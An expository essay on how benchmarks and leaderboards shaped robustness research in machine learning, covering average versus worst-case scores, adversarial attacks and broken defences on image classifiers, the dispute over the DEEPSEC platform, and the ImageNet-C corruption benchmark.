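# How benchmarks and leaderboards changed robustness research in machine learning

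## What a robustness score averages and what it takes the worst of

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are worse than the ones it learned from, or just different. For example, a camera may fog up, a hospital may replace its scanner, or someone may deliberately alter an image to make the model misread it. Much of the research developed around *classifiers*, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier might label a photograph as showing a dog, or a comment as abusive. Developers train a classifier on many examples with known answers, the *training set*, and then measure it on examples held back from training, the *test set*. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of the test set that the classifier gets right.

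A *benchmark* turns this procedure into a public contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, which sets what the model must predict; a dataset split into training and test parts; a metric; and a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by their scores. Under the working definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a research community adopts them as its shared means of comparison. The best-known benchmark in computer vision is ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories.

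### Why machine learning ranks its models

Around 1960, several American laboratories were developing methods for computers to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other laboratories' methods on them. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6%. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the failed method, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, probably the first documented split of this kind.

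The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded artificial intelligence generously in the 1960s, with few conditions and disappointing results, and funding collapsed in the 1970s. When the agency resumed funding in 1986, its project manager Charles Wayne introduced the *Common Task Framework*, which combined a precisely defined task, an explicit numerical measure of success, and a neutral government body to run the tests, so funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. One complaint was that it felt like being back in first grade, though some laboratories later joined the evaluations without DARPA money. The Netflix Prize, which opened in 2006, added the live public ranking. Netflix offered $1 million for a film recommender 10% more accurate than its own, and about 40,000 teams formed to try. The team that won in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix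 never used the result, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

The reported error in ImageNet's annual challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points in 2012 and set off the general move to deep learning. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019 using the original procedure, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings carry over to other image collections but the absolute scores do not. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, rankings are less stable on newer benchmarks that pool many tasks for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

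### Two operations in one number

Write $f(x)$ for the category that a classifier $f$ assigns to an input $x$, and $y$ for the correct category. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. On a test set of $n$ examples,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

This is a sound estimate of how the classifier will do on fresh examples if the test set is large, was not used to build the model, and comes from the same source as the fresh examples. The last condition often fails in use. This failure is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use or in a test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of such cases, gives the example of a tumour detector that is trained on slides from a few hospitals and then used in another.

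A robustness score summarises results across inputs, and also across either the conditions those inputs come from or the ways they can be altered. For each of the two, the designer can take the average or the worst result. Most disagreements about how to measure robustness are about these two choices.

Suppose there are $K$ conditions, and let $A_c$ be the accuracy on the test inputs under condition $c$. The two obvious summaries are

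$$\text{average over conditions}=\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_cA_c,\qquad \text{worst-condition accuracy}=\min_{c}A_c,$$

where the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. Both average over inputs inside each condition. They differ only in what they do next.

Suppose a street camera operates in clear weather, dusk, rain and fog. Model A correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of the first three conditions and 50% in fog, while model B classifies 80% correctly in all four. With equal weights, both average 80%, so a leaderboard sorted by that average would show a tie. Their worst-condition scores are 50% and 80%, a difference that matters to anyone who depends on the camera in fog. If the conditions are instead weighted by how often they occur, and fog fills 1% of the time, model A scores $0.99\times 90+0.01\times 50=89.6$, against 80 for B. Model A would still score 89.1 if it misclassified every foggy image.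 With A at 50% accuracy in fog, B scores higher only where fog fills more than a quarter of the time.

The choice of score also determines which improvements count most. Suppose A's developers raise the fourth figure, its score in fog, from 50 to 90. The frequency-weighted average rises by 0.4 points, the equally weighted average by 10, and the worst-condition score by 40. A team that picks projects by their effect on a leaderboard therefore has almost no reason to work on fog if the leaderboard uses the frequency-weighted average, but a strong reason if it uses the worst-condition score.

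Weighting by frequency is reasonable because it predicts how many errors the camera will make in a year, provided the mix of weather stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to *corruptions* (damage that no adversary chose, such as noise or blur) as an average that weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the world, although the headline score of their benchmark, ImageNet-C, weights its 15 types equally. The minimum needs no weights, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. If the test data can be any mixture of the listed groups, a model's average accuracy is lowest when all the weight is on the group with the lowest accuracy, because the average is linear in the weights. So A cannot average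 below 50 nor B below 80 in any mix of weather, as long as the list of conditions is complete and the accuracy within each one holds steady.

### Groups and percentiles

Conditions such as fog can apply to every image. Groups divide the inputs themselves, by region, by the person who wrote the text, or by some feature of the picture. *Worst-group accuracy* is the same minimum taken over them,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}A_g,$$

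with $A_g$ the accuracy on the test inputs that belong to group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues built a small case, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data and goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), produced a network with 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. A group with 56 images in 4,795 makes up 1.2% of the data. A model can fail on two in five of them and lose less than half a point from an average taken in those proportions.

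With hundreds of groups the minimum becomes a poor instrument, since somewhere among them a small group will do badly by luck. A *percentile score* is the usual compromise: sort the groups from worst to best and report the accuracy of the one a tenth of the way up,

$$\text{10th-percentile accuracy}=Q_{0.1}(A_1,\dots,A_G),$$

where $Q_{0.1}$ picks out that value among the $G$ groups. Koh and colleagues use it for a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews, with each reviewer as a group. In their 2020 results the model averaged 71.9%, while the reviewer at the 10th percentile got 53.8%, and individual reviewers ranged from 12 to 100%. They also worked out that chance alone, with every reviewer equally easy, would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Roughly a third of the gap between the average and the tail is therefore the size one would expect from noise. The price of the percentile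 is that the reviewers below it could fare still worse without moving the score.

### The worst perturbation for each image

An adversary changes the second operation again, because an adversary can choose a different alteration for every input. The *threat model* states what the attacker may change and know. In the commonest one for images the attacker knows the classifier completely and may shift each pixel by a small fixed amount, small enough that the correct label stays the same. Call the set of allowed changes $\Delta$ and a single change, or *perturbation*, $\delta$. Then

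$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right under every allowed perturbation, then averages over images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a ranking of models by robust accuracy, that computing it exactly under the usual threat models is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Researchers instead run attacks, programs that search for a perturbation that fools the model. Finding one proves a failure, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

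The score depends on whether the minimum over perturbations is taken before or after the average over photographs. Suppose there are two photographs and two allowed perturbations, and the first perturbation fools the classifier only on the first photograph and the second only on the second. Robust accuracy takes the minimum first, so it is 0%, because each photograph has a perturbation that fools the classifier. If the average is taken first, the attacker has to use the same perturbation on both photographs, and the score is 50%. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe adversarial robustness with the minimum outside the probability, $\min_{\delta}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Read literally, that formula describes the easier test, whose score can never be lower than robust accuracy.

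| Score | What it averages | What it takes the worst of |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | test inputs | nothing |
| Average over conditions | inputs, then conditions | nothing |
| Worst-condition accuracy | inputs within each condition | conditions |
| Worst-group accuracy | inputs within each group | listed groups |
| 10th-percentile accuracy | inputs within each group | groups, after setting aside the lowest tenth |
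| Robust accuracy | test inputs | allowed perturbations, separately for each input |

Every row includes an average, even robust accuracy. A model with a robust accuracy of 70% fails on three in ten images under attack, and an attacker who can also choose the image will choose one of those. Taking the minimum over images as well as perturbations would give the true worst case, but the score would be 0 for any classifier with a single error on the test set, so a leaderboard could not use it to rank such classifiers.

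The theory of algorithms ran into the same problem long ago. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard something whenever it is full. For every fixed rule about what to discard, some sequence of requests makes the rule fail every time, so good and mediocre rules have the same worst case. He adds that, outside security, assuming an input chosen to hurt the algorithm is a "rather paranoid and incoherent" way to think about a problem.

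Some researchers have proposed measures between the average and the worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as correct if no more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbations around it fool the model, so $\rho=0.01$ requires success on at least 99% of them. They argue that a few rare perturbations do a disproportionate part of the damage, and that training against all perturbations lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) goes further towards the average and reports, for each input, the probability that the model keeps its answer under random noise. In these terms, adversarial robustness concerns only whether that probability is less than one. Tolerating rare failures seems reasonable for random noise, but much less so against an attacker, who searches for the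 perturbations that cause them.

### The question

From 2018 onward, much robustness research centred on scores like these and the rankings built on them. Did turning worst-case concerns into scores make the field more rigorous, or did it lose what mattered about those concerns?

The first argument for disciplined testing is that robustness is easy to claim but hard to check. Croce and colleagues, who put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers, wrote that it was often unclear which defences improved a model and which only defeated the usual attacks. A common test with fixed rules can expose the difference, much as Highleyman's punch cards did. Roughgarden, despite his doubts about worst-case analysis, credits it with leading researchers to thousands of new algorithms by giving them something definite to beat.

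On the opposite view, a worst case that someone defines in advance, such as 15 kinds of corruption or a limit on pixel changes, becomes a specification that researchers can meet without reducing the failures outside it. Orr and Kang warn that benchmarking risks a "thinning" of the world, in which people stop considering whatever is hard to count. A rising robustness score could then itself do harm by reassuring people who should still be worried.

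## 2013–2019: adversarial attacks, failed defences and the dispute over scoring

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported that a neural network can classify one image correctly and misclassify another that looks the same to a person. The misclassified image is called an *adversarial example*. The finding was hard to reconcile with the networks' high accuracy on test sets. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which can be found as close as you like to any point on a line, although a point picked at random is almost never rational.

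Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures, so evaluators have to search for them deliberately. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails.

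Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to look. A network's *loss*, written $\ell$, is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct category. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's internal weights (the *gradient*) and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

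$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x;y;F_\theta)\big).$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is how much each pixel changes. The attack is called the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes noticeably. They also trained a digit-reading network on such images, and it made fewer errors on ordinary digits.

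### Training against the worst perturbation

Madry and colleagues generalised that training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They began by fixing the attacks that the network should resist, then wrote the goal as a formula. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, $\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(x;y;F_\theta)$, adversarial training solves

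$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N}\ell(x+\delta;y;F_\theta)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of pixel values in an image. The maximum inside the brackets picks out, for each training image, the allowed perturbation that hurts the network most. The minimum outside then chooses weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible.

Like robust accuracy, the inner maximum is infeasible to compute exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD changes the image slightly to raise the loss, pulls any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and repeats this many times, usually from a random starting point near the image. The training program then updates the weights on the altered images.

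Like robust accuracy, the formula from Madry and colleagues takes the worst case for each input and then averages over inputs. It uses the loss instead of a count of right and wrong answers, because that count does not change smoothly with the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training. They presented the formula both as a training goal and as a quantitative measure of robustness.

The weak point of adversarial training is its inner search for adversarial examples. If this search is poor, training can produce a network on which the search fails even though many adversarial examples remain near the inputs.

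### Defences that only stopped the search

*Defensive distillation* was an early defence that failed. Its inventors retrained a network on the probabilities the original network had produced, with a modified final layer, and reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also withstood FGSM. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced this resistance to the very large numbers that distillation feeds into the final layer, which made the standard attack stall. They scaled those numbers down, made two other minor changes to the attack, and got 96.4% of the images misclassified into a category of their choice by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

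*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (August 2016) introduced three stronger attacks, which succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. The attacks were intended as a benchmark for future defences. By 2017 one of the attacks had got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

Testing against strong attacks of this kind became standard practice, and new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed, without a mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that their design left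 the attacker without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper.

The table lists the defences for which they report both the original claim and their own result. The datasets and the size of the allowed change differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

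| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classification | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The output changes in jumps, so its gradient doesn't help an attacker. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The resulting direction was slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. The attack cut the accuracy of a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training to 30%, which is lower than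 adversarial training achieves alone.

One defence resized images at random, which changed the gradient each time the network ran, so attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend replaces an incoming image with a more probable one nearby, through a long computation in which the gradient vanishes. Attackers got around this by substituting a simpler computation.

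In each case, the defence's designers had measured how hard it was to find adversarial examples and had read the result as evidence that few existed. Some of the original results already showed signs of this problem. The adversarially trained thermometer model kept 80% accuracy against its designers' own attack, which had full access to the model, but only 67% against attack images made on a different network, although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit.

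The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break were both forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the method of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. The other kept 15% when the limit was half as large. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training against small changes to every pixel gave only limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

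### Rules for testing a defence, and for choosing the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) was an attempt to stop the cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. Its nine authors included Papernot, an inventor of defensive distillation, as well as Carlini, Athalye and Madry. They asked anyone proposing a defence to state a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness without one. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random draw, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

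Above all, Carlini and colleagues called for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence after its inventors have finished it. They argued that running well-known attacks at their default settings was not enough, because researchers had tuned those attacks only to earlier defences. They proposed checks for faulty tests. For example, if each pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so a classifier that still does better than guessing has not been tested properly. They also asked researchers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and his co-authors had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them.

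Carlini and colleagues begin the checklist in their guidelines by warning readers not to follow it mindlessly. They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they observed that the defence of Madry and colleagues, among the strongest then known, did not satisfy them all. The guidelines are therefore an awkward basis for a ranking, because much of the work of evaluating a defence is deciding which attack might defeat it, and that differs for each defence.

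Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic doubt about the attacker assumed in all these tests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which the rules apply. They asked researchers to favour situations that exist, and called a rough outline of such an example the "bare minimum".

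The usual small-perturbation rules fit few attackers well. They are a fairly good match for an advertiser who wants an advertisement to get past an ad-blocker and still look as designed. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, tint it or add a border, as long as the picture is still worth looking at. A malware writer can change as much of the file as they like, provided the program still does its damage. Researchers often cite an attacker who makes self-driving cars misread road signs, but Carlini and colleagues note that such a person may have little financial reason to do so.

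They nevertheless defended the small-perturbation model, which they called "highly limited", as a useful exercise. It is precise enough to measure, and a network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under the looser limits of real attacks. This is a reason to take low scores seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust high ones, because a network that resists tiny changes may still fail when an image is cropped or given a border.

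### DEEPSEC and the average attacker

In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The field seemed to need a common test of this kind. The project's page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. They ran the attacks against the defences, averaged the results for each defence, and marked the highest average in bold.

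Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, objected to averaging a defence's results across attacks, because security, unlike ordinary fault tolerance, requires worst-case analysis. For CIFAR-10, the defence in bold was NAT, a form of adversarial training, which had the best average accuracy. But under actual attacks it had been less accurate than the method of Madry and colleagues, however the perturbation was measured.

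A small example shows how far an average over attacks can mislead. Take ten images and three attacks. Attack A breaks images 1 to 3, attack B breaks images 4 to 6, and attack C breaks images 7 to 9. Each attack leaves 70% of the images standing, so average robustness is 70%. Only image 10 survives all three, and an attacker who owns all three programs will try each of them on every image. The true figure is at most 10%. Let $s(a,x)$ equal 1 if the classifier is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ attacks and $n$ images,

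$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}s(a,x)}_{\text{average over attacks: }70\%}\qquad\underbrace{\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}s(a,x)}_{\text{worst single attack: }70\%}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}s(a,x)}_{\text{worst attack on each image: }10\%}$$

Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guidelines both recommend the score on the right, which uses the worst attack on each image. If all three attacks broke the same three images, that score would be 70% and the average would not change. The gap in the example is about as wide as it can get, and Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the worst single attack often gives a score very close to the one on the right.

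Even then, an average can mislead, because weak attacks raise it. Suppose one defence stops two weak attacks on every image but fails on 90% of images against a strong attack. Its average is 70%, though only 10% of its images are safe from all three. A second defence that fails on the same 40% of images under every attack averages 60%, and 60% of its images are safe. The average wrongly ranks the first defence higher, and adding another weak attack to the suite would raise that defence's average to 77.5%.

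DEEPSEC also averaged over threat models that measure the size of a change differently. Carlini explained that a score of 60% described an attacker who first picks a threat model at random, which limits the largest change to any one pixel (50% of the time), the overall size of the change (45%) or the number of pixels changed (5%). The attacker then picks at random one of the attacks studied under that limit, and fails with it 60% of the time. No attacker would behave like this, because someone with a method that works uses it.

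Carlini also found errors in DEEPSEC's attacks. DEEPSEC reported that the FGSM attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on a network that reads handwritten digits, but his own version reached 66% on the same network. The JSMA attack succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official code, and PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 100% in earlier work. When he ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the differences in the published comparison were within random variation. DEEPSEC had also trained its version of the defence by Madry and colleagues with too small a network, and for 20 passes through the data instead of the 83 the method calls for.

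DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for one attack against a defence and 16.3% for a stronger, related attack. It measured the first rate on 134 images and the second on 1,000, so the attacks succeeded on about 52 and 163 images respectively.

### The reply from DEEPSEC's authors

Part of the argument took place on the public page that hosts DEEPSEC's code, where Carlini opened a thread on 26 February 2019 titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. DEEPSEC generated its adversarial images once, on an undefended network, and then tested every defence on those same images. He compared this to building a processor that stores the bytes of each number in a new order. All existing malware would fail on it because none had been written for that order, but the processor would be no more secure.

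The authors replied that their paper had said at the outset that it considered an attacker who knows the network but is unaware of any defence. They wrote that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. They added that users could run the attacks directly on most defended networks by swapping in a different model file. In a separate thread about the averages, they agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee.

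They had a point that a platform needs a procedure anyone can run with the same result, whereas an adaptive attack needs someone who has studied the defence. But that does not justify DEEPSEC's conclusion that the defences were "more or less effective". According to Carlini, most of them offered no robustness to the best attacks then known.

On 16 March he narrowed his request, saying the authors could study an attacker unaware of the defence but should say so in the abstract and at every general claim. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against an attacker with full knowledge.

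The platform changed little after that. The ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for DEEPSEC dates the last code change to 21 May 2019 and lists 15 open issues. The project's page still says users can determine whether their models "are resistant to current adversarial attacks". But Dong and colleagues took up the criticism in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which lists attacks on undefended models, faulty implementations and averaging among the flaws they tried to avoid in their own platform.

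Individual re-evaluation by experts remained the most reliable test, but experts did far too little of it. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Published guidance did not guarantee careful reviewing either. In 2024, IEEE S&P, which had earlier accepted DEEPSEC, accepted another flawed paper. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the defence's evaluation code.

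Researchers wanted an evaluation that any author could run unchanged, that gave a model credit for an image only if it withstood every attack, and that could expose a bad defence without an expert's help. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks released in 2020, was built to meet that demand, although Tramèr and colleagues argued the same year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

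## 2018–2019: ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier errs on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather or image processing, with no simulated attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich first described it in 2018 and published the final version in 2019, while security researchers were arguing about how to simulate attackers.

They wrote this change of aim into their definitions. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of the ordinary images. The *corruption robustness* of a classifier $f$ is then

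$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

the chance that it is right about an image after a corruption drawn at its natural rate. In their words, this is "average-case performance on corruptions", whereas adversarial robustness is "worst-case performance on small, additive, classifier-tailored perturbations".

The mean corruption error averages over a fixed list of corruptions, so anyone with the images can compute it exactly, without searching for a damaging perturbation. Many tests of defences had failed at that search. Carlini's objection to DEEPSEC, that it tested every defence on images made in advance, does not apply to ImageNet-C, because corruptions such as fog do not change in response to the classifier.

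### Why they left the attacker out

Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed out that speech recognition researchers concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind, and paid less attention to sounds designed to fool a machine, because ordinary noise was everywhere and still an unsolved problem. Computer vision researchers had the opposite priorities. Adversarial examples had become such a popular subject that researchers often wrote "robustness" when they meant adversarial robustness.

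Some researchers had studied ordinary damage to images, but each group picked its own kind. One group used impulse noise to cause errors in Google's Cloud Vision service, and another compared people with neural networks on blurred and noisy pictures. Researchers who choose the damage themselves can pick a kind that their new method handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a common dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

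Testing a classifier on corruptions it was trained on reveals little about how it handles other corruptions. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 studies of robustness to natural corruptions. In 18 of them, the researchers had also added corruptions to the training data, and in 10 of those 18, the training and test corruptions appeared to match.

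Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted to show which classifiers were preferable in safety-critical applications, and they compared machines with people, who cope easily with snow, blur and pixelation. An average suits this aim less well than their other aims, since the person responsible for a dangerous system usually needs to know how it performs in the worst conditions.

### Seventy-five kinds of damage

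ImageNet-C is built from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are separate from the training set. A program corrupts each image in 15 ways, which are grouped into four families.

| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the graininess of light itself; impulse noise, from bit errors |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom |
| Weather | snow; frost on the lens; fog; brightness |
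| Digital | contrast; elastic stretching of small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as running from "negligible to pulverizing". That makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Some corruptions are partly random, so each photograph gets its own fog pattern, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted images and ask researchers to use them instead of generating their own, so that everyone tests on the same pictures. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

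Researchers can fit a classifier to ImageNet-C by training it on the benchmark's 15 types of corruption. In the first draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discouraged it and asked researchers to state whether they had done it. Training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, remained acceptable, as did the usual cropping and mirroring of images.

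ImageNet-C also includes four extra corruption types, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and colour saturation. A team can tune its method on these and save the main 15 for the final test. The 15 types are meant to represent kinds of damage that aren't on the list as well, but if a classifier has trained on them, its score only shows how well it handles those 15.

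Researchers can break the rule against training on the test corruptions without noticing. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 using AutoAugment, a standard recipe for varying the training images. They learned afterwards that it alters brightness and contrast, two of the 15 test corruptions, and warned readers not to compare their corruption results directly with other people's.

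### From 75 error rates to one number

The calculation begins with the classifier's error rate on undamaged images, $E^f_{\text{clean}}$, the percentage it gets wrong. The classifier then goes through the 75 damaged copies, which gives an error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ for each severity $s$ and corruption type $c$. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty. They add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 challenge winner. The result is the *corruption error* for that type:

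$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

They report it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every type, and a score of 57 means 57% as many errors as AlexNet. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the plain average over the 15 types, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so mCE can fall without any gain in resistance to damage. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error before dividing:

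$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average of these 15 figures is the *relative mCE*, which compares how much accuracy the two classifiers lose when the images get worse.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The table gives ResNet-50's results on five of the 15 corruption types. Its error rates in the table are its corruption errors multiplied by AlexNet's error rates.

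| Corruption | AlexNet error rate | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 error rate | ResNet-50 relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | about 54% | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | about 47% | 132 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | about 77% | 107 |
| Frosted glass | 82.6% | 89 | about 74% | 126 |

Changes in brightness add about 8 points to ResNet-50's error and 13 to AlexNet's. Frosted glass adds about 50 points to ResNet-50's error and 39 to AlexNet's. Across all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Its mCE is much better than AlexNet's, but it loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely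 changed".

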